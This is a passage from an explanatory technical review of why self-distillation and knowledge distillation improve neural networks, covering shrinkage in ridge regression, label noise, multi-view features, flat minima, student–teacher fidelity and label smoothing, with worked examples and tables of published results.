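Here $R(f)$ measures complexity, for instance the total curvature of $f$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

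Any list of $K$ labels is a sum of $K$ fixed patterns, or components, which depend on the inputs and on $R$ but not on the labels. If $R$ penalises curvature, the components look like waves, from slow swells to rapid ripples. Each has a positive number $d$, which is large when a function can follow that component at little cost in complexity. A slow wave has a large $d$ and a ripple has a small one. Write $z$ for the amount of one component in the labels and $u$ for the amount in the fitted function. The problem then splits into $K$ separate ones, each of which is to minimise

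$$(u-z)^2 + \frac{c}{d}\,u^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $u - z + \frac{c}{d}u = 0$, and therefore

$$u = \frac{d}{c+d}\,z$$

So the fit keeps a share $d/(c+d)$ of each component and discards the rest.

### What several fits keep

Self-distillation replaces the labels with the model's predictions and fits again. The first fit shrinks each component $z$ of the labels to $\frac{d}{c+d}z$. If the penalty $c$ stays constant, each later fit multiplies the result by the same factor, so $\big(\frac{d}{c+d}\big)^n$ of the original component remains after $n$ fits.

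Suppose the data have two components, with $d = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, and the penalty stays at 0.1. The last column of the table shows a single fit with a stronger penalty, chosen to keep as much of the large component as repeated distillation does.

| Number of fits | Share kept, $d=1$ | Share kept, $d=0.1$ | Share kept, $d=0.1$, one stronger fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.250 | 0.323 |
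| 3 | 0.751 | 0.125 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.063 | 0.177 |

Three fits and one fit with a stronger penalty both keep 0.751 of the large component, but the three fits keep only about half as much of the small one. Repetition is therefore more selective than a stronger penalty. However strong the penalty, the fraction of the large component that a single fit keeps can never be more than 10 times the fraction it keeps of the small one, because 10 is the ratio of the two $d$ values here, but four fits exceed this limit.

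This selectivity helps if the small components are mostly noise. Mobahi and colleagues illustrated this with 11 noisy points from a sine wave and a penalty on curvature. Self-distillation first brought the curve closer to the true wave, but later rounds flattened it too much. The formula depends on how heavily each component is penalized, not on whether it reflects the true function. If the small components had been a real but intricate feature of the data, even the first extra round would have made the fit worse.

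### Why the process ends in collapse

With a constant penalty, the function would shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Mobahi and colleagues instead fixed a tolerance $\epsilon$ and, in each round, looked for the least complex function whose mean squared error on the current labels was at most $\epsilon$. The tolerance determines the penalty $c$, which has to grow each round because the labels shrink while the permitted error stays the same.

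In the two-component example, suppose the labels start with an amount of 1 in each component, and the tolerance is such that the first penalty is again 0.1. The second fit then has a penalty of about 0.48 and leaves 0.614 and 0.086 of the two components. The third has a penalty of about 4.4 and leaves 0.113 and 0.002. By now the labels are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is within the tolerance. It also has no complexity at all, so it is the solution, and every later round returns it again. In general, collapse comes as soon as

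$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k^2 \le \epsilon$$

for the labels of the current round. Mobahi and colleagues proved that the process lasts for at least

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y_0\rVert}{\sqrt{K\epsilon}}-1\right)$$

rounds of self-distillation, where $\lVert y_0\rVert$ is the length of the original label vector and $\kappa$ is the largest $d$ divided by the smallest. The bound is cautious. For the example it gives 0.18 of a round, and two take place before the collapse.

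A smaller tolerance delays collapse and eventually makes the shrinkage more selective, but each round changes the predictions less. At a tolerance of zero, the predictions equal the labels, so self-distillation has no effect.

Mobahi and colleagues then self-distilled ResNet and VGG networks over many rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the original training labels fell steadily, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. They also trained networks without distillation, stopping them at the same training losses as the distilled ones. The test accuracies differed, so self-distillation is not equivalent to early stopping.

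These curves rise and then fall as predicted, but that shape is weak evidence for one particular mechanism. The mathematical link to networks is the neural tangent kernel result that an infinitely wide network trained with squared error and very small steps behaves like this kind of regression. In that limit, the components are fixed before training starts. Practical networks have limited width and change their internal features as they learn, and most are trained with cross-entropy, for which Mobahi and colleagues had experiments but no proof. Their analysis also covers only students trained without the true labels.

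### Noisy labels and the weight on the teacher

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, brought the labels back in. They studied ridge regression, which fits a linear function and penalises the squared size of its coefficients. The components are now directions in the input data, and $d$ measures how much the training inputs vary along each one. The student's targets mix the teacher's predictions and the labels, again with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If the teacher keeps a share $s = d/(c+d)$ of a component, the student keeps

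$$k = s\,\big[1-\alpha(1-s)\big]$$

How much should it keep? Let the true coefficient along a component be $\theta$, and let each label contain independent random noise with variance $\gamma^2$. The expected squared error in estimating $\theta$ is

$$(1-k)^2\theta^2 + k^2\,\frac{\gamma^2}{d}$$

The first term is bias, from discarding part of the truth. The second is variance, from keeping part of the noise. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increases the bias and reduces the variance. The sum is smallest at

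$$k^* = \frac{d}{d+\gamma^2/\theta^2}$$

This has the same form as the ridge formula, with $\gamma^2/\theta^2$ in place of the penalty. If every component has the same $\theta^2$, one penalty is ideal for all of them and self-distillation gives no improvement. If $\theta^2$ varies, so does the ideal penalty, and a student with a second adjustable number, $\alpha$, can come closer to all the ideal penalties at once.

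Das and Sanghavi found that with heavy noise the best $\alpha$ is greater than 1, which gives the labels a negative weight, and they call this "anti-learning". The two-component example shows why it can make sense. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a single student keeps 0.785 of the large component and 0.125 of the small one. Three ordinary fits remove as much of the small component but keep less of the large one. With $\alpha = 2$, the small component disappears and 0.744 of the large one remains.

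Any student can beat a badly tuned teacher, so a harder test is to compare the student with ridge regression using the best possible penalty. Das and Sanghavi proved that the best student outperforms this ridge estimator if, for example, the true coefficients are largest in the directions where the data vary most. They also proved that for some problems it never does, whatever the amount of noise.

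To try this on images, they froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on data with some deliberately wrong labels. The next table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy a student gained over its teacher when it trained only on the teacher's probabilities. The network was a ResNet-34, and the wrong labels were random.

| Wrong labels | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
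|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

The benefit grew with the label noise, and there was no benefit with clean labels. Negative label weights helped further in most of the tests with 50% wrong labels. On Caltech-256, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.5 increased the ResNet-34's gain from 8.54 to 10.04 points. For a VGG-16 network, the gain was 2.01 points with $\alpha = 1$ and 5.86 with $\alpha = 3.5$. The teacher and student had the same penalty in all the tests, so a teacher with a stronger penalty might have achieved part of these gains without a student.

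The theory assumes that label errors are independent of the inputs. Das and Sanghavi also tested more realistic mistakes, such as confusing a shark with a ray, and the students still improved. But these errors still fell on random images within a class. An error that annotators make consistently, such as rating one group's essays lower, is a pattern in the data. If the pattern is strong, it sits in a large component, and self-distillation will preserve it better than it preserves rare but correct details. These results show that self-distillation can improve accuracy when label mistakes are scattered, but they give no reason to expect a less biased student.

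Das and Sanghavi also proved a result for classification with cross-entropy, where the two classes are equal in size and a fraction $p$ of the labels is flipped at random. When $p$ is small, the teacher classifies every example correctly despite the flipped labels. When $p$ is close to one half, neither model recovers the true labels. For a range of values in between, the teacher gets every mislabelled example wrong and the student gets every example right. For one setting of the penalty, the proof covers values of $p$ from 37.5% to 46.1%, so with 40% of labels flipped, the teacher is 60% accurate and the student 100%.

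If a cat is mislabelled "dog", the teacher learns to predict "dog" for it, but with less confidence than for real dogs, because the example resembles the other cats. The student therefore trains on a weaker version of the error, and the correctly labelled cats outweigh it. But the student is also less confident about the correctly labelled examples.

This perfect repair depends on strict assumptions. Examples of different classes must have nothing in common, and any two examples of the same class must be equally similar. The theorem also assumes the limit of infinite data, where accuracy is the same on the population and the training set. Real photographs meet none of these assumptions, but the gains with frozen networks suggest that a weaker form of the effect remains.

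### How much repetition can add

In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024), Pareek, Du and Oh allowed a different $\alpha$ in every round and chose them jointly to minimise the final error. After $m$ rounds, the share kept of each component is $s$ times a polynomial in $s$ of degree $m$, whose coefficients depend on the $\alpha$ values. With as many rounds as there are components, these values can make every share equal its ideal value $k^*$ as long as no two components have the same $d$, and further rounds add nothing.

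Repeated self-distillation can help a lot when the truth lies entirely in one of $r$ components. The ideal model would keep most of that component and discard the others, which a single ridge penalty cannot do. Pareek and colleagues constructed problems of this kind in which the best ridge model has an excess error (the error beyond the unavoidable noise) of at least $0.98\,r\gamma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of training points. With $r$ rounds of self-distillation, the excess error is at most $\gamma^2/n$, which is smaller by a factor of nearly $r$.

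Their theorem also compares $r$ rounds with a single round, but with a much less favourable constant. The proven minimum error for one round is about $r\gamma^2/(517n)$, so the theorem guarantees an advantage for repetition only with more than about 517 components. The theorem also concerns special problems. Pareek and colleagues proved that repetition gives no improvement over well-tuned ridge regression if the components all have the same $d$, or if the truth is spread equally over them. They measured error only at the training inputs and assumed that the best weights are known.

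In practice, the weights must be estimated from validation data. Pareek and colleagues showed that the error is a quadratic function of suitably transformed weights, so for one round, training three students and fitting a parabola is enough. They tried up to two rounds on three public data sets. On the air quality data, the squared error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. Two rounds also helped on the aircraft noise data, but self-distillation did not help on the household energy use data.

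For air quality, the chosen values of $\alpha$ were −0.9 and −16.2. The second student therefore trained with a weight of 17.2 on the original labels and −16.2 on the previous model, unlike a born-again network, which imitates its teacher. More rounds can never hurt in this analysis because the weights can be chosen to undo an unhelpful round. They led to collapse in the previous analysis, where Mobahi and colleagues held $\alpha$ at 1.

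### Self-distillation as a correction to the penalty

Theory from 2026 gives a simpler account of what one round does. By the ridge formula, the difference between what the teacher keeps and what a student trained only on the teacher keeps is

$$s - s^2 = \frac{cd}{(c+d)^2} = -c\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial c}$$

So, to a first approximation, moving from the teacher towards this student has the same effect as slightly increasing the penalty, and moving the other way has the same effect as slightly reducing it. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) used this identity to prove that a student with the best $\alpha$ is strictly better than its teacher whenever a small change in the penalty would alter the teacher's error. The best $\alpha$ is positive if the teacher's penalty is too weak and negative if it is too strong.

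When the teacher is over-penalised, ordinary imitation worsens the fit by shrinking an already shrunken function. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Moniri and Hassani that a student trained only on such a teacher's predictions cannot improve on it. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the shrinkage. With $\alpha = -1$, the retained share of the small component in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

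The result of Dang and colleagues needs no assumptions about how the data arose, and it holds even when the test data differ from the training data. It does require the best $\alpha$, which they can estimate from the training data without fitting a series of students. It guarantees an improvement only when the teacher's penalty is not the best one. When the teacher already has the best penalty, a student with the same penalty does no better, although one with a different penalty occasionally does. Dang and colleagues derived a test for this and applied it to four data sets. Self-distillation beat the best ridge model on data about blog comments and air quality, but not on crime statistics or on CIFAR-10 images described by the features of a pretrained ResNet-18.

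They also examined longer chains. If each round mixes the previous round's targets with the new predictions, using the best weight each time, the error never increases. If each round goes back to the original labels and only the latest weight can be adjusted, the error can increase. Going back to the labels is more common with networks, so a decline over generations does not necessarily mean that the networks are over-regularised.

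*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) revisits how many rounds of self-distillation are needed when the data vary strongly in a few directions and equally in all others. With $s$ strong directions, $s$ rounds are generally necessary and sufficient to reach the lowest error possible for any method that chooses what share of each component to keep. The paper leaves open why self-distillation would be preferable to fitting those shares directly, and whether a similar result holds for simple neural networks.

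### Soft targets as less noisy labels

A related argument for classification does not depend on ridge regression. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that some inputs are ambiguous. For example, 70% of careful annotators might call a blurred photograph a cat and 30% a dog. A data set normally contains one annotator's answer, so the label is a random draw from these probabilities.

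Suppose a student gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. Its loss on this photograph is 0.22 if the label happens to be "cat" and 1.61 if it is "dog". The average is 0.64, with a standard deviation also of 0.64. If the target is the true pair of probabilities, the loss is always 0.64. Over a whole data set, the variance of the loss $\ell$ for a fixed student has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big]$$

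The first part comes from which inputs $x$ are in the data set, and the second from which labels they received. Using the true probabilities as targets removes the second part and leaves the average loss unchanged. Training then minimises a more reliable estimate of the error on new data. In a small simulation with known probabilities, this improved accuracy most when there were few training examples.

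No real teacher has the true probabilities, and Menon and colleagues showed that an imperfect teacher adds an error that depends on how far its probabilities are from the true ones. A good teacher therefore gives accurate probabilities, though it may not classify the most examples correctly. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers classified more images correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities on test images became less reliable. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) adds evidence from Bayesian teachers, which average over many plausible parameter settings and tend to give better probabilities. A ResNet-18 student reached 73.32% accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher and 76.28% with the Bayesian version. Students also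 improved with Bayesian teachers in all five other pairings.

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the variance argument does not explain why a student's accuracy should improve. The objection is fair, because the bounds concern the loss, and a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. A more serious problem for born-again networks is that Menon and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that teacher and student train on separate data, whereas a born-again student trains on the same images as its teacher. The teacher already assigns nearly all of its probability to those images' labels. If it has memorised a wrong label, the soft target is wrong too.

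### What regression leaves out

The regression results have the same difficulty with teachers whose predictions nearly equal the labels, because replacing the labels with those predictions should change very little. Yet born-again DenseNets improved by about a point on the ordinary labels of CIFAR-100, while Das and Sanghavi's students did slightly worse than their teachers on the same data set with no labels corrupted. The experiments differ in many ways, most notably in that the DenseNet students learned their features from scratch, while Das and Sanghavi trained only a final layer on frozen features, which is close to the problem the theory solves.

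Regularised regression also has only one solution for a given set of targets. A teacher and student both trained on the labels would be identical, so any difference between them must come from their targets. However, two networks trained on the same labels from different random starting values are not identical, and they may classify different images correctly. A student network can therefore combine what it learns from its teacher with features it would have found without the teacher.

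## Networks that learn different features of the same images

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained the same 28-layer Wide-ResNet ten times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. All ten networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, and their test accuracy averaged 81.51%, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. Averaging their outputs raised test accuracy to 84.69%, so they can't all have made the same mistakes. A new network trained to match that average reached 83.81%, and one trained to match a single network reached 83.56%.

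These students had the same design as the original ten, so the originals had the capacity to be more accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the originals fell short because images of a class usually contain several features, any one of which is enough to recognise the class, and training on labels more or less stops once a network has found one.

### Wheels, windows and headlights

You can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs show all three, but a car seen from the front may have no visible wheels. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are two classes with two features each: wheels and headlights for cars, ears and eyes for cats. In Allen-Zhu and Li's version of this example, 80% of the images in each class show both features ("multi-view" images), 10% show only the first and 10% only the second ("single-view" images). Every image also contains one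 feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength. For instance, a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

Suppose a network's starting values favour wheels and ears. Training strengthens its response to those two features first, and the network soon correctly classifies all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the training set. These images then almost stop influencing the training, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1. The other 10%, such as pictures of cars with hidden wheels, still have large gradients, but there are too few of them for the network to learn to recognise headlights in general. It memorises them instead, from accidental details of each picture. Those details do not recur in new photographs, so the network ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on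 the test images.

A network with different starting weights might learn headlights and eyes. It would also score 90%, but it would fail on different images. If each network has an even chance of learning any given feature, the chance that ten networks all miss it is 1 in 1,024, so the average of their outputs can use nearly every feature.

### What the soft targets add

In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, a photograph shows a car with visible wheels and headlights that look slightly like eyes. A student that detects wheels and ears already classifies it correctly, so it can learn little more from the label "car". But some networks in the ensemble have learned to detect eyes, and they give "cat" a small score. The ensemble's outputs for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while the student's are 2 to 0.

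To match the ensemble, the student has to raise its "cat" output on this photograph. Its response to ears doesn't help, because nothing in the picture looks like an ear. Only the headlights resemble part of a cat, the eyes, so training strengthens the student's response to eyes. Afterwards the student can recognise a cat whose ears are out of the frame. It has learned a feature of cats from pictures of cars, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 from pictures of other digits.

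In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network that has learned only half of the features. The student's random start leads it to learn another random half in the usual way, and the teacher's small probabilities lead it to learn the teacher's half as well. The student misses a feature only if it is in neither half, which happens a quarter of the time instead of half. The student therefore resembles a two-network ensemble compressed into one network. In the example, its error would fall from 10% to 5%.

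This explanation gives dark knowledge a specific function. It also fits the born-again experiment in which shuffling the probabilities of the wrong answers removed about two-thirds of the gain, though it does not explain why the rest remained. The mechanism works for any feature that predicts the label, including spurious ones. If most of the cars in a data set are on tarmac, then tarmac predicts the label "car", and a student could combine shortcuts like this from its teacher with its own.

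### The theorem and its assumptions

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for artificial images made of many small patches. Each class has two features, each feature appears in a few patches, and the remaining patches contain noise or faint traces of other features. All features are entirely distinct, and no labels are wrong. A small fraction $\mu$ of the images are single-view. The number of classes must be very large, and each class has only a few single-view training images.

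The network has one layer of pattern detectors whose outputs are added up. For weak inputs, a detector's output grows with the fourth power of the input, so its gradient grows with the cube. A detector that by chance starts out slightly closer to wheels than to headlights therefore learns wheels much faster and ends up detecting almost only wheels.

With high probability, the test errors are then:

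| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| One network trained on labels | 0.49μ to 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of one network | at most 0.26μ |

The last result also requires the two features of a class to be about equally prominent. In its proof, the student learns from the labels first and from the teacher afterwards, whereas the students in the experiments learned from the teacher from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li tried both orders and got almost the same accuracy.

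### Ensembles and students on CIFAR-100

The next table shows test accuracy in per cent. The first number in a network's name is its depth, and the second, if there is one, is how many times wider it is than the standard design. "Ten trained as one" means training the sum of ten networks as a single large model. Because of memory limits, the two widest designs used six and four networks instead of ten.

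| Model | One network | Ten averaged | Ten trained as one | Student of the ten | Student of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03 | 83.18 | 80.53 | 82.67 | 82.25 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Random features | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

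The ResNet results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the sizes of the gains don't match. By the theorem, a student of the ensemble should keep nearly all of the ensemble's gain, but the ResNet students kept between 40% and 84% of it. A student of one network should gain half as much as a student of the ensemble, but in the ResNet results it gained 66% to 89% as much. Some of the benefit of self-distillation may therefore come from something other than the teacher's extra features.

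The model in the last row cannot learn features. It uses fixed features from a randomly initialised ResNet, and training only decides how to combine them, as in the regression problems of the previous section. Averaging ten such models helps because each has different features. Training them together helps even more because it can choose the best combination of all the features at once. But a single student has only its own fixed features, so it cannot learn those of the other models. The pattern is reversed for networks that learn their features. Training ten as one gives little or no benefit, presumably because the labels provide little further training signal once any part of the large model has found one good feature per class.

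The contrast is less clear in the other random-feature experiments. On CIFAR-10, self-distillation improved three of the nine models, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Allen-Zhu and Li also used a stricter baseline for the random-feature students, comparing them with the best of ten runs and the ResNet students with the average run.

Two further experiments support the idea that distilled students share features. Averaging the outputs of ten label-trained ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 4.75 points, but averaging those of ten students of that ensemble raised it by only 1.41, so combining the students helped much less. Allen-Zhu and Li also took the output of the first part of a trained ResNet-28-2, split its channels (separate feature maps) into eight groups, and trained a new network on each group. Individual accuracy fell from 76.09% to 70.84%, a modest loss given that each network received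 only one-eighth of the channels. The accuracy of their averaged outputs fell only from 80.33% to 78.75%, though together the eight networks still had all the channels.

Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence against the idea that averaging helps simply by cancelling random errors. Averaging gave no consistent benefit on artificial data without a multi-view structure, even with 10% of the labels wrong. Microsoft's plainer account of the work, *Three mysteries in deep learning*, adds that 100 networks are typically no better than ten. This is weaker evidence, because averaging ten networks would already cancel most of any independent errors.

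### Looking for the features inside networks

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, directly tested the multi-view theory's description of the data. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and defined a network's features as the 50 main directions in which the activations of its last hidden layer vary. They then grouped matching features across networks and recorded which features each image contained. Networks with different seeds did learn different features, and the more features two networks shared, the more errors they tended to share. But images with few features were classified correctly more often than images with many, whereas in the multi-view theory images with fewer features are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues proposed instead that typical images have a few common features and unusual images have many rare ones.

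Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, used the same method on CIFAR-100 and found the opposite relationship, with the networks more confident about images that had more features. They suggest that telling a beaver from an otter takes several clues, whereas a wheel may be enough to identify a car among ten classes. So this part of the theory may fit only some data sets.

Kang and Kim also compared 20 ResNet-18 students with 20 label-trained ResNet-18 networks and 20 ResNet-152 teachers. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the label-trained networks shared 96, which supports the claim that distillation passes features on. The students used about 60 features per image and the label-trained networks about 71, which seems to contradict a theory in which students learn more. But these counts include every feature used by any of the 20 networks in a group, so the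 students' count would fall if they had all learned much the same features, even if each one had learned more. The teachers were also much larger than the students, so this was not self-distillation.

Language models provide indirect support. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimated, from fitted curves, that the loss would approach 3.43 as a single model grew larger and 3.34 as more 300-million-parameter models were averaged together. It attributes the difference to multi-view data. Training each member of the ensemble for longer with weaker regularisation lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, although those settings were worse for a model used alone. The members may have learned more varied features, but averaging could equally have removed the extra noise from overfitting.

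### The flat-minimum account

Pham and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss around the final parameters. Training ends at a minimum of the loss as a function of the parameters. On new data the loss is slightly different, and its minimum is a small distance $\delta$ away. If the curvature is $h$, the extra loss on new data is about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.1$, a curvature of 2 adds 0.01 and a curvature of 20 adds 0.1, so a flatter minimum should generalise better. The loss has a curvature in every direction, and researchers usually report the largest one and their sum, which is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

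*Be Your Own Teacher* (2019) had raised the idea earlier, using a different kind of self-distillation in which a network's deeper layers teach its shallower ones. It found that the resulting networks tolerated random changes to their parameters better. Pham and colleagues measured curvature in born-again ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks. On CIFAR-10, the first student had a lower trace and a lower maximum curvature than its teacher, and later students had values close to the first student's.

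That matches the accuracies, which rose in the first round and then mostly levelled off. Taken literally, the multi-view account predicts further progress, because if each new student added its own random half of the features, the missing share would fall from a half to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the gains from repeating self-distillation became "very incremental". Their theory does not predict this, though it is consistent with it if students learn their teachers' features imperfectly.

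The flat-minimum account has trouble with other results from the same paper. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima, produced sharper networks than self-distillation did, yet without data augmentation they were more accurate. Augmentation made the teachers both sharper and more accurate. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the figures were:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Trace | Largest curvature |
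|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23 | 197.5 | 9.2 |
| 1st student | 95.94 | 205.8 | 11.2 |
| 2nd student | 95.67 | 98.6 | 8.3 |
| 3rd student | 95.17 | 271.7 | 12.9 |

The most accurate network was slightly sharper than its teacher, and the much flatter second student was less accurate than the first.

Measures of flatness are also unreliable. In many networks, multiplying one layer's parameters by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes some curvatures by a factor of 100. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) therefore included measures that such rescaling does not affect. Across several network designs and image collections, networks trained with weight decay, augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation often reached sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet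 were more accurate. The study did not test distillation, but its results make it hard to infer better generalisation from flatness alone.

Recent measurements of distilled students also disagree. In *Weakly Supervised Tuberculosis Localization in Chest X-rays through Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the student had a smaller trace than its teacher and was better at locating signs of disease. *SPRKD* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, found that ordinary distillation ended on a steep ridge between two regions of high loss. *DOT* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) had found that distillation led to flatter minima, but that the teacher's targets made the student fit the labels less well.

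### Separating the explanations

A third possibility is that distillation only makes training more efficient. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied models such as linear and logistic regression, with a student that has access to only some of the teacher's inputs. They proved that training on the labels and training on the teacher's targets lead to the same solution, but that the teacher's targets make training less noisy because they remove the random variation in the labels. The advantage disappears when the labels have none. These models have only one solution, so neither different features nor flatter minima can contribute. More efficient training could explain why a student outperforms a teacher whose training ended too early, but not why it outperforms one that had stopped improving.

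Data augmentation provides a test of the multi-view account. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) extends the theory to augmentation that removes some of an image's features. This turns multi-view images into single-view ones, so the network has to learn both features from the labels alone. Self-distillation should then help less. Pham and colleagues' augmentation included blanking out part of each image, yet self-distillation helped about as much with augmentation as without it, or more. This counts against the multi-view account, although blanking out one patch may leave most features visible.

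A more direct test would give the student the same initial weights and order of training images as its teacher. Both would have to match, because *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying either one alone provides most of the benefit of an ensemble. The student should then favour the features that the teacher already has, so the multi-view account predicts that most of the gain would vanish. If soft targets instead help by leading to flatter minima, the gain should remain.

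It would also help to look at which images a student gets right and its teacher gets wrong. If the multi-view account is correct, a network trained only on the labels, with the same starting weights and image order as the student, should also get many of these images right. The flat-minimum account does not predict that overlap.

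## How much of its teacher a student copies

A student can outperform its teacher only on inputs where their answers differ. Whether retraining can improve behaviour therefore depends on how closely the student matches its teacher and which of the teacher's answers it copies.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, which is how closely a student matches its teacher, separately from generalisation, which is accuracy on new data. Their simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer.

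The easiest test in "Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" used a small teacher network that was trained on only 200 handwritten digits and classified about 85% of test images correctly. With enough extra images to learn from, a student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, a 20-layer ResNet student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 77% of test images. With 56-layer ResNets, adding artificial images to the student's training data raised agreement, but not to 80%, and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than any one student, closer agreement slightly improved the student's accuracy.

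### Why identical networks disagree

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* had attributed the mismatch between students and teachers to the students' limited capacity, because small students differed most from the largest teachers. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, since a student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same parameters. Stanton and colleagues found that training does not reach this solution. The 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes over the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

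They then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. When the teacher's parameters made up 25% or less of the blend, training still settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%.

Starting the student from the parameters the teacher had before training changed neither the student's agreement with the teacher nor its accuracy. A full test of the multi-view account would also need to show the student the training images in the same order as the teacher saw them.

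A student can agree closely with its teacher without having copied it. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with a student of a different teacher. That student often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the teacher's own student did.

### Label smoothing as an explanation

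If students copy so loosely, something else may explain much of their improvement. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, proposed that it is mostly the softness of the targets. Label smoothing mixes the true label $y$ with equal probabilities for all $K$ answers, while distillation at a temperature of 1 mixes it with the teacher's probabilities $p$:

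$$\text{smoothing: } (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{distillation: } (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p_k$$

With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing assigns a target probability of 0.901 to the correct class and 0.001 to each of the others. Label smoothing and distillation both discourage extreme confidence, but only distillation depends on what the teacher has learned.

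Yuan and colleagues tested how much the teacher's knowledge matters by using bad teachers. A ResNet-18 trained for a single pass over CIFAR-100 was only 15.48% accurate, yet it raised the accuracy of the small network MobileNetV2 from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet-18 raised it to 71.05%. When the roles were reversed, the weaker MobileNetV2 improved a ResNet-18 from 75.87% to 77.28%. But random guessing among 100 classes gives 1% accuracy, so even the worst of these teachers had learned something about which objects look alike.

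Experiments with an artificial teacher give cleaner evidence. This teacher assigned a probability of 0.99 to the right answer and divided the rest equally among the other classes, and a high temperature then softened the distribution. On CIFAR-100, it improved MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.50 points, compared with 2.67 for a real teacher and 0.94 for ordinary label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the real teacher was better for all four networks, but by only 0.06 to 0.26 points.

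So softness can account for most of the gain in some experiments, but it accounted for less in the born-again experiments, where shuffling the wrong answers' probabilities removed about three-fifths of the gain. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that a teacher trained with label smoothing had an error of only 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%, much worse than that of a student whose teacher was trained on ordinary labels. If softness were all that mattered, the smoothed teacher should have been at least as useful.

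### A twin and a uniform teacher

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tried to separate copying from softening in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. Including revisions from 2026, the study covers 4,189 models, nine network designs and seven data sets of images, sound and text, and compares distilled students with two controls.

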